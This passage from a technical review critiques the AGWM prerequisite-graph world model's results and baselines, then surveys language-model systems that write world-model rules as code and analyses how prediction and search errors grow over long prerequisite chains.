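| Harvest | 1 | 263.4 | 21.19 | 313.9 → 218.5 | 36.90 → 7.72 |
| MiniHack | 2 | 1,496.2 | 1,021.2 | 238.2 → 17,564.8 | 388.0 → 2,148.4 |
| Relay | 3 | 621.3 | 6.11 | 615.8 → 627.1 | 9.74 → 3.17 |
| Crafter | 3 | 5.07 | 5.56 | 3.45 → 7.27 | 3.83 → 8.28 |
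| Cascade | 4 | 205.6 | 16.78 | 305.2 → 116.4 | 26.95 → 7.67 |
| Craftax-Classic | 4 | 0.0041 | 0.0894 | 0.0040 → 0.0041 | 0.0875 → 0.0919 |

AGWM's error is about 100 times lower than the plain model's on Relay and 12 times lower on Cascade, but slightly higher on Crafter and 22 times higher on Craftax-Classic. Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to how much of the image each event changes. Collecting an item in Relay changes two large squares, while crafting a pickaxe in Crafter changes a small icon, so even a perfect graph could hardly reduce the error there. This explanation is sensible, and it implies that pixel error is a poor measure of whether a model has learned the prerequisites.

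The big gains are weaker evidence for a prerequisite graph than they seem, because the vector g contains no such graph in Relay, Cascade, Forage and Harvest. In these four games, g has one bit per item, recording whether the agent has collected it, and no arrows or reachable bits. This effectively gives the decoder a direct list of which squares have changed colour. AGWM's error was also 12 times lower on Harvest, where no item requires another, so the gain doesn't depend on prerequisites.

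The plain model's errors in these games are suspiciously large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a uniformly mid-grey picture has a squared error of at most 0.25. The plain model's error is 0.62 on Relay and 0.26 on Harvest. Harvest differs from Forage mainly in having two more items and two more colours, yet the plain model's error is 23 times higher on Harvest. Some of its training runs may have failed. Zhang and colleagues report no spread between seeds for any of these four games.

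Most of the numbers also don't fit the paper's account of errors that build up over a rollout. In Forage, Harvest and Cascade, both models make smaller errors at step eight than at step one. In KeyDungeon, AGWM's advantage shrinks from 0.0062 at the first step to 0.0033 at the last. The main example of errors building up is MiniHack, where the plain model's error grows 74-fold, but the published figures are inconsistent. The step-eight error of 17,564.8 would alone add 2,196 to an eight-step average, yet the reported average is only 1,496.2. That average also varies by 1,116.5 between seeds, so AGWM's lower figure could be chance.

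The bad result on Craftax-Classic needs the same caution, because the researchers measure error there between learned codes rather than between pictures. If each model learns its own encoder, a model whose codes are small numbers gets small errors however little it has learned about the game. SC-Only is the plain model plus the classifier, yet its error is 75 times higher. A change in the scale of the codes would explain that better than the model having learned much less.

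### Detecting events

Zhang and colleagues treat counterfactual detection accuracy as the more important measure for Craftax-Classic. They describe it as accuracy on decisions where a structure-changing event is at stake. AGWM scored 98.6% on this measure and the plain model scored 2.5%.

The paper gives no formula for the score. It puts the score for random guessing at 5.9%, or one in 17, which is the chance of picking the right action from Crafter's list. But the classifier answers a yes-or-no question, so random guessing should give quite a different score. If the score counts only real events and ignores false alarms, a classifier that always predicts an event would get 100%, and the fivefold weighting pushes AGWM's classifier towards predicting events.

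The comparison is also uneven. AGWM's score comes from a two-layer classifier trained with the rest of the model. For the plain model, the researchers froze the trained network and then trained a linear probe, a single layer that predicts the answer from the memory h_t. A linear probe misses anything the memory stores in a more complicated form. Since events are rare, a probe trained without the extra weighting may also learn never to predict one. Such a probe would score 0%, which is exactly what the plain model scored in three of the four environments.

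Zhang and colleagues argue that the plain model's memory is too small for a deep technology tree. This seems unlikely, because the memory holds 512 numbers and the whole state of the Craftax-Classic graph fits into 15 bits. AGWM's memory also holds 512 numbers.

Crafter provides a better test of the argument, since Craftax-Classic copies its rules. AGWM detected 98.6% of events in one and 0% in the other. An obvious difference is that the observation in Craftax-Classic lists the inventory as numbers, whereas in Crafter the model has to find it in an image. So the 98.6% may depend heavily on receiving the relevant facts in readable form. (The researchers also drew the two graphs differently, with 11 items and 16 arrows for Crafter and 15 items and 30 arrows for its copy, and they rated one three deep and the other four. A prerequisite graph drawn by hand reflects its designer's choices as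 well as the game.)

The Crafter score also seems to rest on very few cases. SC-Only averaged 24.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.7 and one seed at 54.5%. Three seeds scoring six, two and zero out of 11 would give these same figures. With only 11 cases, one more correct answer would raise a seed's score by about nine points.

A second measure is how accurately a model predicts the next graph. AGWM scored 99.6% on Craftax-Classic and 99.9% on KeyDungeon. The plain model, which was never trained to predict the graph's bits, scored 90.8% and 87.4%. On Crafter all the models scored 100%, including the two that detected no events. Most bits stay the same at most steps, so a model can predict nearly all of them correctly and still miss every unlock.

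### What the held-out tests held out

The claim about new rule combinations rests on three tests:

| Training data | Test data | AGWM's detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KeyDungeon, levels 1 to 3 | Level 4, with "cross-color" rules | 90.9 |
| KeyDungeon, levels 1 to 4 | Level 5, with a longer chain | 100.0 |
| Craftax-Classic, tiers 0 and 1 | Tiers 2 and 3 | 87.9 |

Zhang and colleagues ran neither the plain model nor SC-Only on these three tests, according to a note to their results, although they write that the plain model "collapses" on out-of-distribution configurations where AGWM succeeds. AGWM's scores might therefore be far better than a baseline's or no better at all. They report no spread between seeds for the two KeyDungeon scores, and 90.9% is 10 out of 11, so that test may also have been tiny.

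The rules were not fully held out either. AGWM's schema for Craftax-Classic covers all four tiers, so the model had the arrows leading to the iron pickaxe before training began, although they were missing from the trajectories. In KeyDungeon, the five nodes are finding the key, picking it up, reaching the door, unlocking it and reaching the goal, and none of them includes a colour. If a cross-colour rule means that a red key opens a blue door, it changes what the model has to recognise in the picture but not the graph.

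Even with the arrows supplied, AGWM has no obvious way to use them for items it has never encountered. If the training data stop at tier 1, the achieved bits for tiers 2 and 3 are always 0. The graph encoder is a linear layer, so an input that is always 0 contributes nothing to its output, and training can't determine the weights for those bits. When the agent first gets iron, the corresponding bit therefore adds an essentially arbitrary vector to e_t. The graph predictor has also learned that these bits never switch on, and the frontier constraint can't correct this because it can only prevent bits from switching on.

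AGWM could still score 87.9% because the score comes from the event classifier, which only has to predict whether something in the graph will change. In expert trajectories, crafting and placing actions nearly always succeed, while walking never changes the graph. A classifier that has learned this could do well in tiers 2 and 3 without having learned what iron requires. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AGWM has learned that collecting "some" item enables "some" next item. That regularity is useful, but to get a diamond, an agent has to know which item enables it.

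The Craftax-Classic test involves a longer chain of prerequisites with unfamiliar steps. It doesn't meet Nam and colleagues' definition of compositional shift, which requires familiar values in new combinations, because having iron is a value that never occurred in training.

### Does the content of the graph matter?

If AGWM works by tracking prerequisites, a wrong graph should make its predictions less accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested this on KeyDungeon by replacing the graph in a trained model.

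| Graph during the rollout | Error under ordinary rules (thousandths) | Error growth under new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct graph from an oracle | 4.95 | 1.12× |
| AGWM's own predictions | 5.23 | 1.34× |
| Graph that never updates | 5.76 | 1.17× |
| All zeros | 19.54 | 6.06× |
| No graph (plain model) | 9.19 | Not reported |

Error growth is the error at step eight divided by the error at step one. Under new rules, a stale graph from training did slightly better on this measure than AGWM's predictions. The difference is well within the variation between seeds, but the result still doesn't show that updating the graph helps with new rules, which is the point of the method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stale graph does well because its pattern of ones and zeros resembles the graphs used in training, while a vector of zeros does not. This explanation is probably right, and it implies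 that the network responds to whether a graph looks like a training graph and only a little to whether it is correct.

The results under ordinary rules support the same conclusion. The oracle's graph lowers the error by 4.24 thousandths compared with the plain model, and a graph frozen at its initial state provides 3.43 of that, or about 80%. AGWM's predictions add another 0.53, which is roughly the size of the variation between seeds. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something other than following the agent's progress. One possible source is the training labels, which teach the network to represent keys and doors even if the graph is useless later on. In a test with a quarter of the KeyDungeon data, the event labels alone gave the whole benefit: SC-Only had an error of 14.76 and AGWM 14.94, against 16.64 for the plain model. With all the data, the three models all had errors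 of about 12.3, although in the main results AGWM halved the error on the same game.

Growth ratios can also be misleading. The plain model's error on Relay grows by only 2% over eight steps because it is already very large at the first step.

The experiment on the OR rule is even harder to interpret. On Craftax-Classic, error grew 1.10-fold for the full model, 51-fold for the plain model and 137-fold for the full model without the OR rule. It grew 136-fold for another version without the OR rule, which used an oracle's graph. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model must not be allowed to forget items, but with an oracle's graph there should be nothing for a predictor to forget. In both versions without the OR rule, the standard deviation is larger than the average, which with three seeds means that one run went badly wrong and the others were much milder. In the paper's conclusion,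 they attribute these results to the frontier constraint, although the experiment removed the OR rule.

These numbers are also inconsistent with others in the same paper. The main results show no growth in error on Craftax-Classic for either model, but a test of different settings shows AGWM's error growing about 1.6-fold. The main text describes 500,000 training steps in batches of 64, while the appendix describes 100 passes through the data in batches of 16. One caption separates results of a "prior architecture" from those of the current one, so the numbers may come from different versions of the model. There appears to be no public code or revised paper that would show which numbers are right.

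### Prerequisites that go away

Zhang and colleagues open their paper by noting that an action can stop being possible when its prerequisites are destroyed. AGWM can't represent this in a rollout, because the OR rule never changes a bit from 1 to 0.

This does no harm in the crafting world, where the agent keeps everything, but it matters constantly in Crafter. An agent that has spent its last piece of wood can't make a stone pickaxe, yet the graph marks the pickaxe as reachable because the agent's wood bit is still on. The error arises because the graph records what the agent has ever achieved, while F(s) depends on what it has now.

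In a more dangerous case, from LavaCross, drinking a levitation potion switches on the item in AGWM's schema for lava that the agent can cross. According to NetHackWiki's *Levitation*, an ordinary potion can wear off after as few as ten turns, and an agent still above the lava could die at once. In AGWM's rollout, the lava stays safe forever. Levitation also immediately prevents some actions, such as picking things up from the floor.

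The schema may not fit the task. According to MiniHack's *Lava Crossing* page, each level in the version that Zhang and colleagues name contains only one of the five objects that can get the agent across, chosen at random. Unless the researchers restricted the levels, most contain no potion, and in those the agent crosses the lava without passing through the first two nodes of the graph. A correct schema would need an OR among prerequisites, as in subtask graphs.

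Automated planners make the same simplification on purpose. In the STRIPS format, each action has a delete list of the facts it makes false. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) describes how planners ignore these lists to quickly estimate the distance to the goal. The planners then use this estimate to guide their search through the real problem, in which facts can still become false. AGWM has no such second stage, so any errors its rollouts make about lost items remain in its predictions.

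### Experiments that would isolate the graph

The easiest experiment to add is a run of the plain model and SC-Only on the three held-out tests. All the models should use the same kind of classifier with the same weighting, and the results should list missed events and false alarms separately.

A second control would train the plain model on the same labels as AGWM. The model would learn to output the 60 bits of the graph but would never receive them as input. If it then matched AGWM, the labels would account for the gain. *Informed POMDP* (2023) introduced a method for this kind of training, Informed Dreamer, in which a world model learns to predict extra information about the state that is available only during training. This often sped up learning and improved policies, but it made results worse in some environments. *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used Informed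 Dreamer as a baseline by changing only the outputs of DreamerV3's decoder, so it takes little work to set up. A strict comparison would also include *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), which uses a second encoder to fix a weakness in how the original learns from the extra information.

One could test the effect of the arrows themselves by training AGWM with only the achieved bits, and again with the same number of arrows between randomly chosen items. Since the achieved bits already determine the rest, the arrows can help only by making the pattern easier to learn. If AGWM did equally well with random arrows, that would show that the network wasn't using the prerequisites.

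AGWM was built to predict correctly what happens when a prerequisite is missing, but none of the published measurements tests this directly. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, has a suitable design. It alters a successful sequence of actions so that it should fail, then checks whether the model still predicts success. Its "optimism bias" score runs from 0, for a model that predicts every failure, to 1, for a model that predicts success every time. Craftax-Classic would make this test easy to run, because Matthews and colleagues expose the whole game state as a single object. A researcher could delete the pickaxe from the inventory, have the agent mine, and check whether the model still predicts stone. Making the same edit in the middle of a rollout would show how much the OR rule worsens predictions when the agent loses something.

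A test of generalisation to new rule combinations would have to change the arrows in the prerequisite graph, as Mars does when it alters Crafter's recipes. For example, the pickaxe might now need stone and no table. The test could give AGWM its old schema, a corrected one, or a graph inferred from a few episodes by a method like MSGI. If only the corrected schema brought a large gain, that would show that the model can use a new graph when someone supplies it. Only a gain from the inferred graph would support the claim that the model generalises without an oracle.

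AGWM's design includes an actor and a critic that learn from its rollouts, but Zhang and colleagues report no rewards, achievements or completed tasks for any environment. They mention ALFWorld only as an example of one action unlocking another. Researchers could test whether any of the differences in prediction affect what the agent does by training the same actor inside AGWM, the plain model and the plain model with extra labels, then counting how often each agent collects a diamond in Craftax-Classic.

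## World models written as explicit rules and programs

Zhang and colleagues drew AGWM's prerequisite graph by hand, and methods that infer a graph from experience still need a fixed list of subtasks or predicates. A language model can instead read a record of what happened and write the rules itself, in words or in program code. Systems of this kind share a loop:

1. An agent acts, and the system records each state, action and result.
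2. A language model reads some of these transitions and proposes rules that would explain them.
3. The system runs the rules on recorded transitions and compares the predictions with what happened.
4. It drops rules that predict badly, gives them less weight, or asks the language model to repair them.

Some systems repeat the loop as the agent collects more data. In the crafting world, suppose the agent tries to mine with empty hands and nothing happens. The language model might write this:

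```
if action == "mine" and inventory["pickaxe"] == 0:
    return "fails"
```

The rule depends only on the action and the pickaxe, so it applies wherever the agent stands and whether or not it has a flower. In a world with 15 yes/no items, a rule about one missing item covers 16,384 of the 32,768 possible states, including ones the agent has never visited. An ordinary neural network can learn the same regularity, but nothing in its structure prevents the flower from affecting its predictions.

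Checking rules against data can't rule out a false condition, such as having a flower, if it fits the data as well as the true one, having a pickaxe. The language model will probably choose the pickaxe anyway, because its training text included material about Minecraft. That knowledge fills gaps in the data correctly only if the new world resembles the worlds described in that text.

### How small programs combine

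Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, build a world model from many small Python programs, which they call experts. One expert might set the player's horizontal velocity to −2 if the player is on a platform and the action is "left". For each attribute of each object, the model multiplies the experts' predictions:

p(next value) ∝ Π_i p_i(next value)^θ_i

Here p_i is the probability that expert i gives to a value, and θ_i is that expert's weight. An expert whose condition doesn't hold gives every value the same probability. This multiplies all the candidates by the same number, which cancels when the model rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so the expert has no influence on the prediction.

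Suppose the velocity can be −2, 0 or 2. The "left" expert has a weight of 1 and assigns these values probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Another expert, which applies when a wall blocks the way, has a weight of 3 and assigns the same values probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The model predicts −2 with 80% probability when there is no wall, and 0 with 98% probability when there is one. The same two experts work for a wall in any position, so the model can handle a new layout.

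The system fits the weights to make the recorded observations as probable as possible, then deletes experts with low weights. For the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, it produced more than 4,000 lines of code. WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes one program for the whole world, produced fewer than 100 lines, and its model incorrectly allowed the player to fly.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave both systems a demonstration of under 1,000 frames for each of two games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, then tested them on the original games and on rearranged versions without new demonstrations. The new Pong has three balls and three opponents, and the new Montezuma level has more enemies and ladders on a different map. The agents could practise for up to 3,000 steps before evaluation, so their scores on the new versions may partly reflect what they learned there. The study also tested PPO,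 which has no world model, for comparison.

| Agent | Pong | New Pong | Montezuma | New Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

A Montezuma score of 100 means the agent got a key, but it did not get one reliably. In a separate count, the planner succeeded in five of nine tries on the original level and four of nine on the new one. Without constraints that rule out impossible scenes, such as the player sinking into the ground, it succeeded in two of nine on each level. These constraints changed next-step prediction accuracy by at most one percentage point, so accuracy was again a poor predictor of task success.

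The new levels rearrange familiar objects under the same rules, and the agent only has to reach the key. The experiment is therefore evidence that the agent can recombine movement and contact rules, but it does not test what the agent can do once it has the key.

### Learning the conditions

Crafter has many more prerequisites. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced OneLife, which writes each rule as a "law" with a condition and an effect. The condition determines whether the law applies to a state and action, and the effect gives probabilities for the few attributes that the law governs. OneLife multiplies the laws' predictions much as PoE-World does, but it includes only laws whose conditions hold and adjusts only the weights of those laws.

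Khan and colleagues rewrote Crafter so that a program can read its complete state as text. A language-model agent explores this version, Crafter-OO, for a single episode without rewards or goals. The agent is told in its prompt that such worlds have hostile creatures, resources and tools, but not which materials a tool needs. Their method, OneLife, then compares consecutive states and uses a language model to propose a law that explains each change.

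This procedure makes prerequisites harder to learn than effects. A failed attempt to mine leaves the stone count unchanged, so it doesn't prompt the language model to write a law about stone. If the model has already written "mining gives stone" without a condition, the failure can lower that law's weight. But fitting weights cannot add the missing condition that the agent needs a pickaxe, so the language model has to get the condition right when it writes the law.

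In the main test, a model ranks the true next state against 6 to 10 altered states that break the rules. In one kind of alteration, the agent crafts an item without the necessary materials. The table also shows how many edits are needed to turn the model's prediction into the true state.

| Method | True state ranked first (%) | Mean reciprocal rank | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5 | 0.322 | 121.5 |
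| WorldCoder | 0.0 | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, PoE-World's weighting | 10.8 | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, no learned weights | 13.0 | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7 | 0.479 | 8.8 |

OneLife did better than the version with PoE-World's weighting in 16 of 23 scenarios. But one episode was not enough for it to learn the rules of Crafter accurately. It ranked the true state first less than 20% of the time, even though it could read the whole state and the game resembles Minecraft.

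The model did better at choosing between plans. In each of three scenarios, Khan and colleagues wrote two plans and simulated them in OneLife, and the better plan scored higher every time. One scenario compared mining stone immediately with making a pickaxe first, and the simulated attempt without a pickaxe failed, as it does in the game. This directly tests the effect of a missing prerequisite, which AGWM's evaluation does not do. But random guessing would get all three choices right one time in eight, and the language model may have already learned that mining stone requires a pickaxe before the experiment.

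### Learning from failures

The value of failed attempts is clearest in an experiment with a neural model. *VIDEAS* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trained language models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to list an action's prerequisites, check each one against a text description of the scene, and predict the action's effects. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the training data by writing out the prerequisites and effects of actions in videos of robots completing tasks. Every action in these videos worked, so if Gemini judged one impossible, the system made it reconsider.

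Wang and colleagues created examples of failure for training by deleting a step, such as grasping an object, that a later step needed. They then tested the models on simulated robot programs, including 25 designed to check whether a model can detect an unmet prerequisite. The 9-billion-parameter model judged 96% of these correctly. Without the 2,400 training samples based on failures, about 7% of the total, its accuracy was 48%, lower than the 72% it scored before any of this training. Its accuracy on correct programs was 92% with or without those samples, so testing only on correct programs would not have revealed the problem.

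*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses failures to write and repair code. It gives a language model balanced examples of success and failure for each type of action and prompts it to write a complete Python world model. It then tests the program on recorded episodes and returns up to 16 wrong predictions to the language model for repair. It accepts a repaired program only if it does better on the whole validation set, which rules out repairs that fix the displayed errors but cause more elsewhere. Across seven text environments, removing the balanced examples lowered average task success from 72.9% to 60.0%, and removing the repairs lowered it to 65.0%.

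A simpler version of PatchWorld, which doesn't store exact wordings from the training data, reached 76.4% overall, slightly more than the 74.4% for the same kind of agent without a world model. In TextCraft, the game of Minecraft recipes, the simpler version solved 95.8% of tasks, although its predictions had an overlap of only 0.28 with the real text, on a scale from 0 to 1. WorldCoder's overlap was 0.88, but it solved only 67.7% of tasks. A prediction can have the wrong wording and still show which action is useful. In ALFWorld, PatchWorld solved only 6.0% of tasks, compared with 17.5% for the agent without a world model.

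*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) writes a separate function for each prerequisite check. If the world model wrongly allows or forbids an action, a language model can add, remove or replace a single function. In a theme-park simulator, CASSANDRA predicted whether an action would work with 85.9% accuracy before these repairs and 94.5% after them. WorldCoder scored 90.5%, and an adapted version of WALL-E, which also writes rules for when actions fail, scored 87.8%. CASSANDRA started with the game's documentation, so it didn't have to discover the prerequisites from experience alone.

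CASSANDRA combines code for the prerequisites of actions with a model of how chance quantities depend on each other. On park layouts kept out of training, an agent that planned with CASSANDRA avoided bankruptcy for 50 days in 95% of runs. An agent that used the same prerequisite code but predicted each chance quantity independently of the others survived in only 29% of runs, so accurate knowledge of which actions are possible was not enough to run the park reliably.

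### Correcting a language model on Mars

In the Mars worlds, a language model's ordinary knowledge of crafting is often wrong. In *WALL-E 2.0*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a language model as the world model and add rules to correct its mistakes. Their world model predicts only whether an action will succeed. They argue that the next state follows from this, because successfully building a table, for example, adds a table and uses up materials. This avoids predicting chance events, but it assumes that the effect of a successful action is known. In some Mars worlds the agent has to learn these effects too, since mining a tree may produce stone.

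WALL-E 2.0 extracts three kinds of knowledge from the agent's experience. Action rules describe when an action fails, for example when the agent tries to make something with no table nearby. A knowledge graph has edges labelled "require", "consume" or "enable", and can include amounts. The "consume" edges can represent materials running out, which AGWM's graph cannot do. A scene graph records where the agent has seen things.

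The language model turns this knowledge into Python functions, which the system then prunes. The system looks at the transitions that the language model predicted wrongly and repeatedly keeps the function that corrects the most remaining errors. For example, if function A corrects errors 1, 2 and 3, B corrects 3 and 4, and C corrects 2, the system keeps A and B and drops C. The published procedure doesn't penalise a function for making correct predictions wrong. A rule like "mining always fails" would get credit for every failed attempt that the language model had expected to succeed. The language model is instructed to produce rules that fit all the transitions in its prompt, but the pruning step doesn't enforce this.

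When the agent proposes an action, the functions can override the language model's prediction and return a suggested change. The agent revises its proposal until the action passes or the agent reaches the revision limit. Zhou and colleagues call this model-predictive control, although the published algorithm checks one action at a time and does not compare whole sequences of actions.

The table compares WALL-E 2.0 with induction from reflection, the method from the original Mars experiments that stores its rules as ordinary text. An asterisk marks worlds with changed task dependencies.

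| World | Score, induction from reflection (%) | Score, WALL-E 2.0 (%) | Reward, induction from reflection | Reward, WALL-E 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (Crafter) | 13.0 | 20.3 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Terrain | 11.8 | 27.8 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Survival | 11.0 | 50.8 | 7.7 | 13.8 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.7 | 8.6 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Task dependencies* | 6.9 | 9.3 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Terrain and task dependencies* | 7.1 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
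| Survival and task dependencies* | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| All three* | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Zhou and colleagues report a large average gain, but almost half of WALL-E 2.0's total score across the altered worlds comes from the survival world, which has the same recipes as Crafter. In the four worlds with changed task dependencies, WALL-E 2.0 has an average score of 4.9% and an average reward of 4.2, compared with 4.2% and 4.0 for induction from reflection. With nine trials per world, differences this small are weak evidence that WALL-E 2.0 is better at learning rearranged prerequisites. Zhou and colleagues also note that the gains shrink when several things change at once, and suggest that their rule format can't express more complex mechanics.

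Their other experiments support rules in code more strongly. Averaged over the altered worlds, the agent's reward was 3.6 without a world model and 3.8 with an uncorrected language model as its world model. Adding the rules to the agent's prompt raised it to 5.5, and using them to correct the world model raised it to 6.7. The pruned set contained six rules. Without pruning, the reward fell to 1.5, worse than with no world model, because a wrong rule in code can block a good action every time.

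WALL-E 2.0 succeeded on 98% of ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks after four rounds of learning. Its predecessor and RAFA, another language-model agent, both reached 95%, or about four fewer tasks. As with other language-model agents on ALFWorld, some of this success may come from the language model's prior knowledge.

### Keeping the rules and changing the roles

A rule that trees give wood is useless if trees give stone. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoleWorld*, write rules about the roles that objects play. One role is a source, an object that yields an item when the agent harvests it with the right tool. The rule for harvesting a source can stay the same when the tool or the item changes:

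| Object | In Crafter | In the Mars world with new task dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Source of wood, needs no tool | Source of stone, needs an iron pickaxe |
| Stone tile | Source of stone, needs a wood pickaxe | Source of diamond, needs no tool |

The agent can then treat part of a rearranged prerequisite graph as familiar rules with new values. It still needs to see evidence of the change, but it has much less to learn than if it also had to work out what harvesting is.

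A strong language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes the roles and rules from at most five episodes of ordinary Crafter. It also writes a program that presents this information to whichever model will act. In the altered worlds, the roles and rules stay fixed and a smaller model plays. RoleWorld starts with the Crafter values as guesses and updates them after each interaction:

new probability ∝ old probability × probability of the observed result

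If a hypothesis predicts wood with certainty, a single observation of stone rules it out. Hypotheses about random outcomes usually take more observations to test. Suppose an object either gives a sapling 10% of the time or never does, and both hypotheses start out equally likely. After ten attempts without a sapling, the 10% hypothesis still has a probability of 26%.

When a prediction has the right form but the wrong value, such as predicting wood when the agent got stone, RoleWorld changes the value. If no new value could explain the result, it reconsiders the object's role. It accepts a change only if the new version explains the whole episode better. The program also encourages the acting model to test doubtful assumptions that matter for its next decision.

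Xiao and colleagues tested two acting models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.6 Luna, with nine random seeds per world. Induction from reflection, PoE-World and WALL-E could learn for five episodes in each altered world before the test. RoleWorld and WorldCoder learned only in Crafter before the test, and ReAct did not learn beforehand. The table shows average Mars scores in percent.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, all seven worlds | Luna, all seven worlds | Luna, three worlds with familiar task dependencies | Luna, four worlds with changed task dependencies |
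|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Induction from reflection | 1.7 | 7.1 | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| PoE-World | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| WALL-E | 1.2 | 6.4 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| WorldCoder | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| RoleWorld | 7.9 | 11.1 | 18.6 | 5.5 |

RoleWorld's large lead with Qwen3-8B is partly due to its teacher, a much stronger model that wrote its rules. Induction from reflection and WALL-E had to write their rules with Qwen3-8B itself. The gap narrows with Luna. However, the teacher can't explain the whole lead, because WorldCoder had the same teacher and transferred poorly.

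The clearest evidence that RoleWorld adapts comes from the world where only the task dependencies change. With Qwen3-8B, it earned an average reward of 6.8 there, compared with 0.9 when it kept its Crafter guesses, 1.4 when it could change values but not roles, and 1.2 without prompts to test its assumptions. Recall can't explain the higher reward, because most of what the model has read about crafting is wrong in that world. But in the world with new survival rules and task dependencies, the full version earned 4.3, less than the 4.8 earned by the version that kept its guesses.

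Xiao and colleagues also measured prediction accuracy separately from play. In ordinary Crafter, they replaced 90% of RoleWorld's stored values with wrong ones and let it update them for 300 interactions. The share of correct values rose from 10% to about 65.5%. Prediction error fell from 51% to 15% on 213 state-action pairs, including cases with missing prerequisites. An agent can therefore recover fairly good predictions well before all of its rules are correct.

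The acting model, a small language model, often failed to use these rules well. When Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a hand-designed planner, the average score rose from 7.9% to 25.8%. In the four worlds with changed task dependencies, the planner averaged about 25%, while DreamerV3 averaged about 9% after a million steps of practice in each. The planner includes its designers' knowledge of how to play, so these results don't compare world models alone, but they show that RoleWorld's rules contain useful information that the acting model couldn't turn into good decisions.

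### What the systems start with

Much of the advantage of explicit rules comes from information that an agent working from images would have to learn.

| System | Form of the state | Other help | Do the tested rules contradict common sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | Objects from a detector, adjusted by hand for each game | Short demonstrations | No |
| OneLife | Complete game state as text | General description of survival games | No |
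| PatchWorld | Text observations | Recorded episodes | Not by design |
| CASSANDRA | Structured data about the park | Documentation, list of which variables are random | No |
| VIDEAS | Text descriptions of scenes | Knowledge from a larger model | No |
| WALL-E 2.0 | Text observations | Language model's knowledge of crafting and households | Yes in Mars, no in ALFWorld |
| RoleWorld | Text observations | Prepared rule language, experience in Crafter | Yes |

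Only the Mars experiments are designed to contradict what a language model is likely to have read. In the others, the model could recall a correct prerequisite from its training text, even on a new map.

RoleWorld also benefits, less obviously, from a rule language prepared in advance. Its teacher chooses from event types and operations that the researchers defined, and Xiao and colleagues limit their claims to changes that the transferred roles and rules can express. Mars suits this design well because it keeps Crafter's objects and achievements and mostly changes what the objects do. If pickaxes broke after ten uses, which never happens in Crafter, the roles learned there would probably not include a counter for wear. RoleWorld could detect that its predictions were failing, but it has no teacher in the new world to write the missing rule.

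## Acting correctly when the chain of prerequisites is longer

RoleWorld's rules led to good play when a hand-designed planner used them, but to poor play when a small language model did. A longer chain of prerequisites makes it harder to act well with a good world model, even if every step is familiar, because the world model has more chances to be wrong and the planner has more sequences to search.

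### How errors grow

If a world model predicts each step correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, it predicts a whole chain of d steps correctly with probability p^d. For p = 0.97:

| Steps in the chain | Chance that every prediction is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 4 | 89% |
| 16 | 61% |
| 64 | 14% |

The model would need 99.3% accuracy per step to get all 16 steps right 90% of the time. In the crafting world, one prediction covers one prerequisite step. But in Crafter the agent also has to walk between materials, so a chain of compositional depth seven can take hundreds of predictions.

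Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, give a bound that doesn't require errors at different links to be independent. If a model that has been right so far gets the next link right with probability at most 1 − δ, it gets through d − 1 links with probability at most (1 − δ)^(d−1). With δ = 0.06 and nine links, it fails at least 42.7% of the time. The bound assumes that the error rate never falls below δ along the chain, which is not true of every model.

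Errors at different steps are often related, which can make a long chain more or less likely to succeed. An early mistake can put the rollout in a situation unlike anything in training, which makes later mistakes more likely. Errors can also cluster in certain episodes. A model that is right throughout 97% of episodes and wrong throughout the rest gets a chain of 16 steps right 97% of the time, compared with 61% if each step independently had a 97% chance of being right. A false rule also produces the same error every time. If the model wrongly predicts that stone can be collected without a pickaxe, its shortest plan for getting stone will leave out the pickaxe and keep failing.

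Replanning lets an agent recover from some of these errors. If the agent observes the real state after each step, it no longer depends on its earlier predictions, so a mistake may only delay it. If it could retry each step once, with the same independent 97% chance, it would complete 16 steps 98.6% of the time. When the mistake comes from a false rule, retrying doesn't help unless the agent also corrects its model. Retrying also can't undo a permanent mistake. In XLand-MiniGrid, for example, a wrong move can destroy the only purple square.

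Published prediction tests are often too short to show how errors grow. AGWM's rollouts lasted eight steps, and in several games the error shrank over those steps. Longer tests alone would not show how well an agent plans, because prediction error is often a poor guide to planning success, as Nam and colleagues found with AnyGoal.

### How search grows

An agent with b actions has b^d possible sequences of d steps. The crafting world has 4^4 = 256 such sequences, and exactly one ends with stone. A world with eight actions and a single chain of eight items has about 16.8 million, and again only one works. A planner that draws 300 sequences at random finds the right one 69% of the time in the first world and about once in 56,000 attempts in the second.

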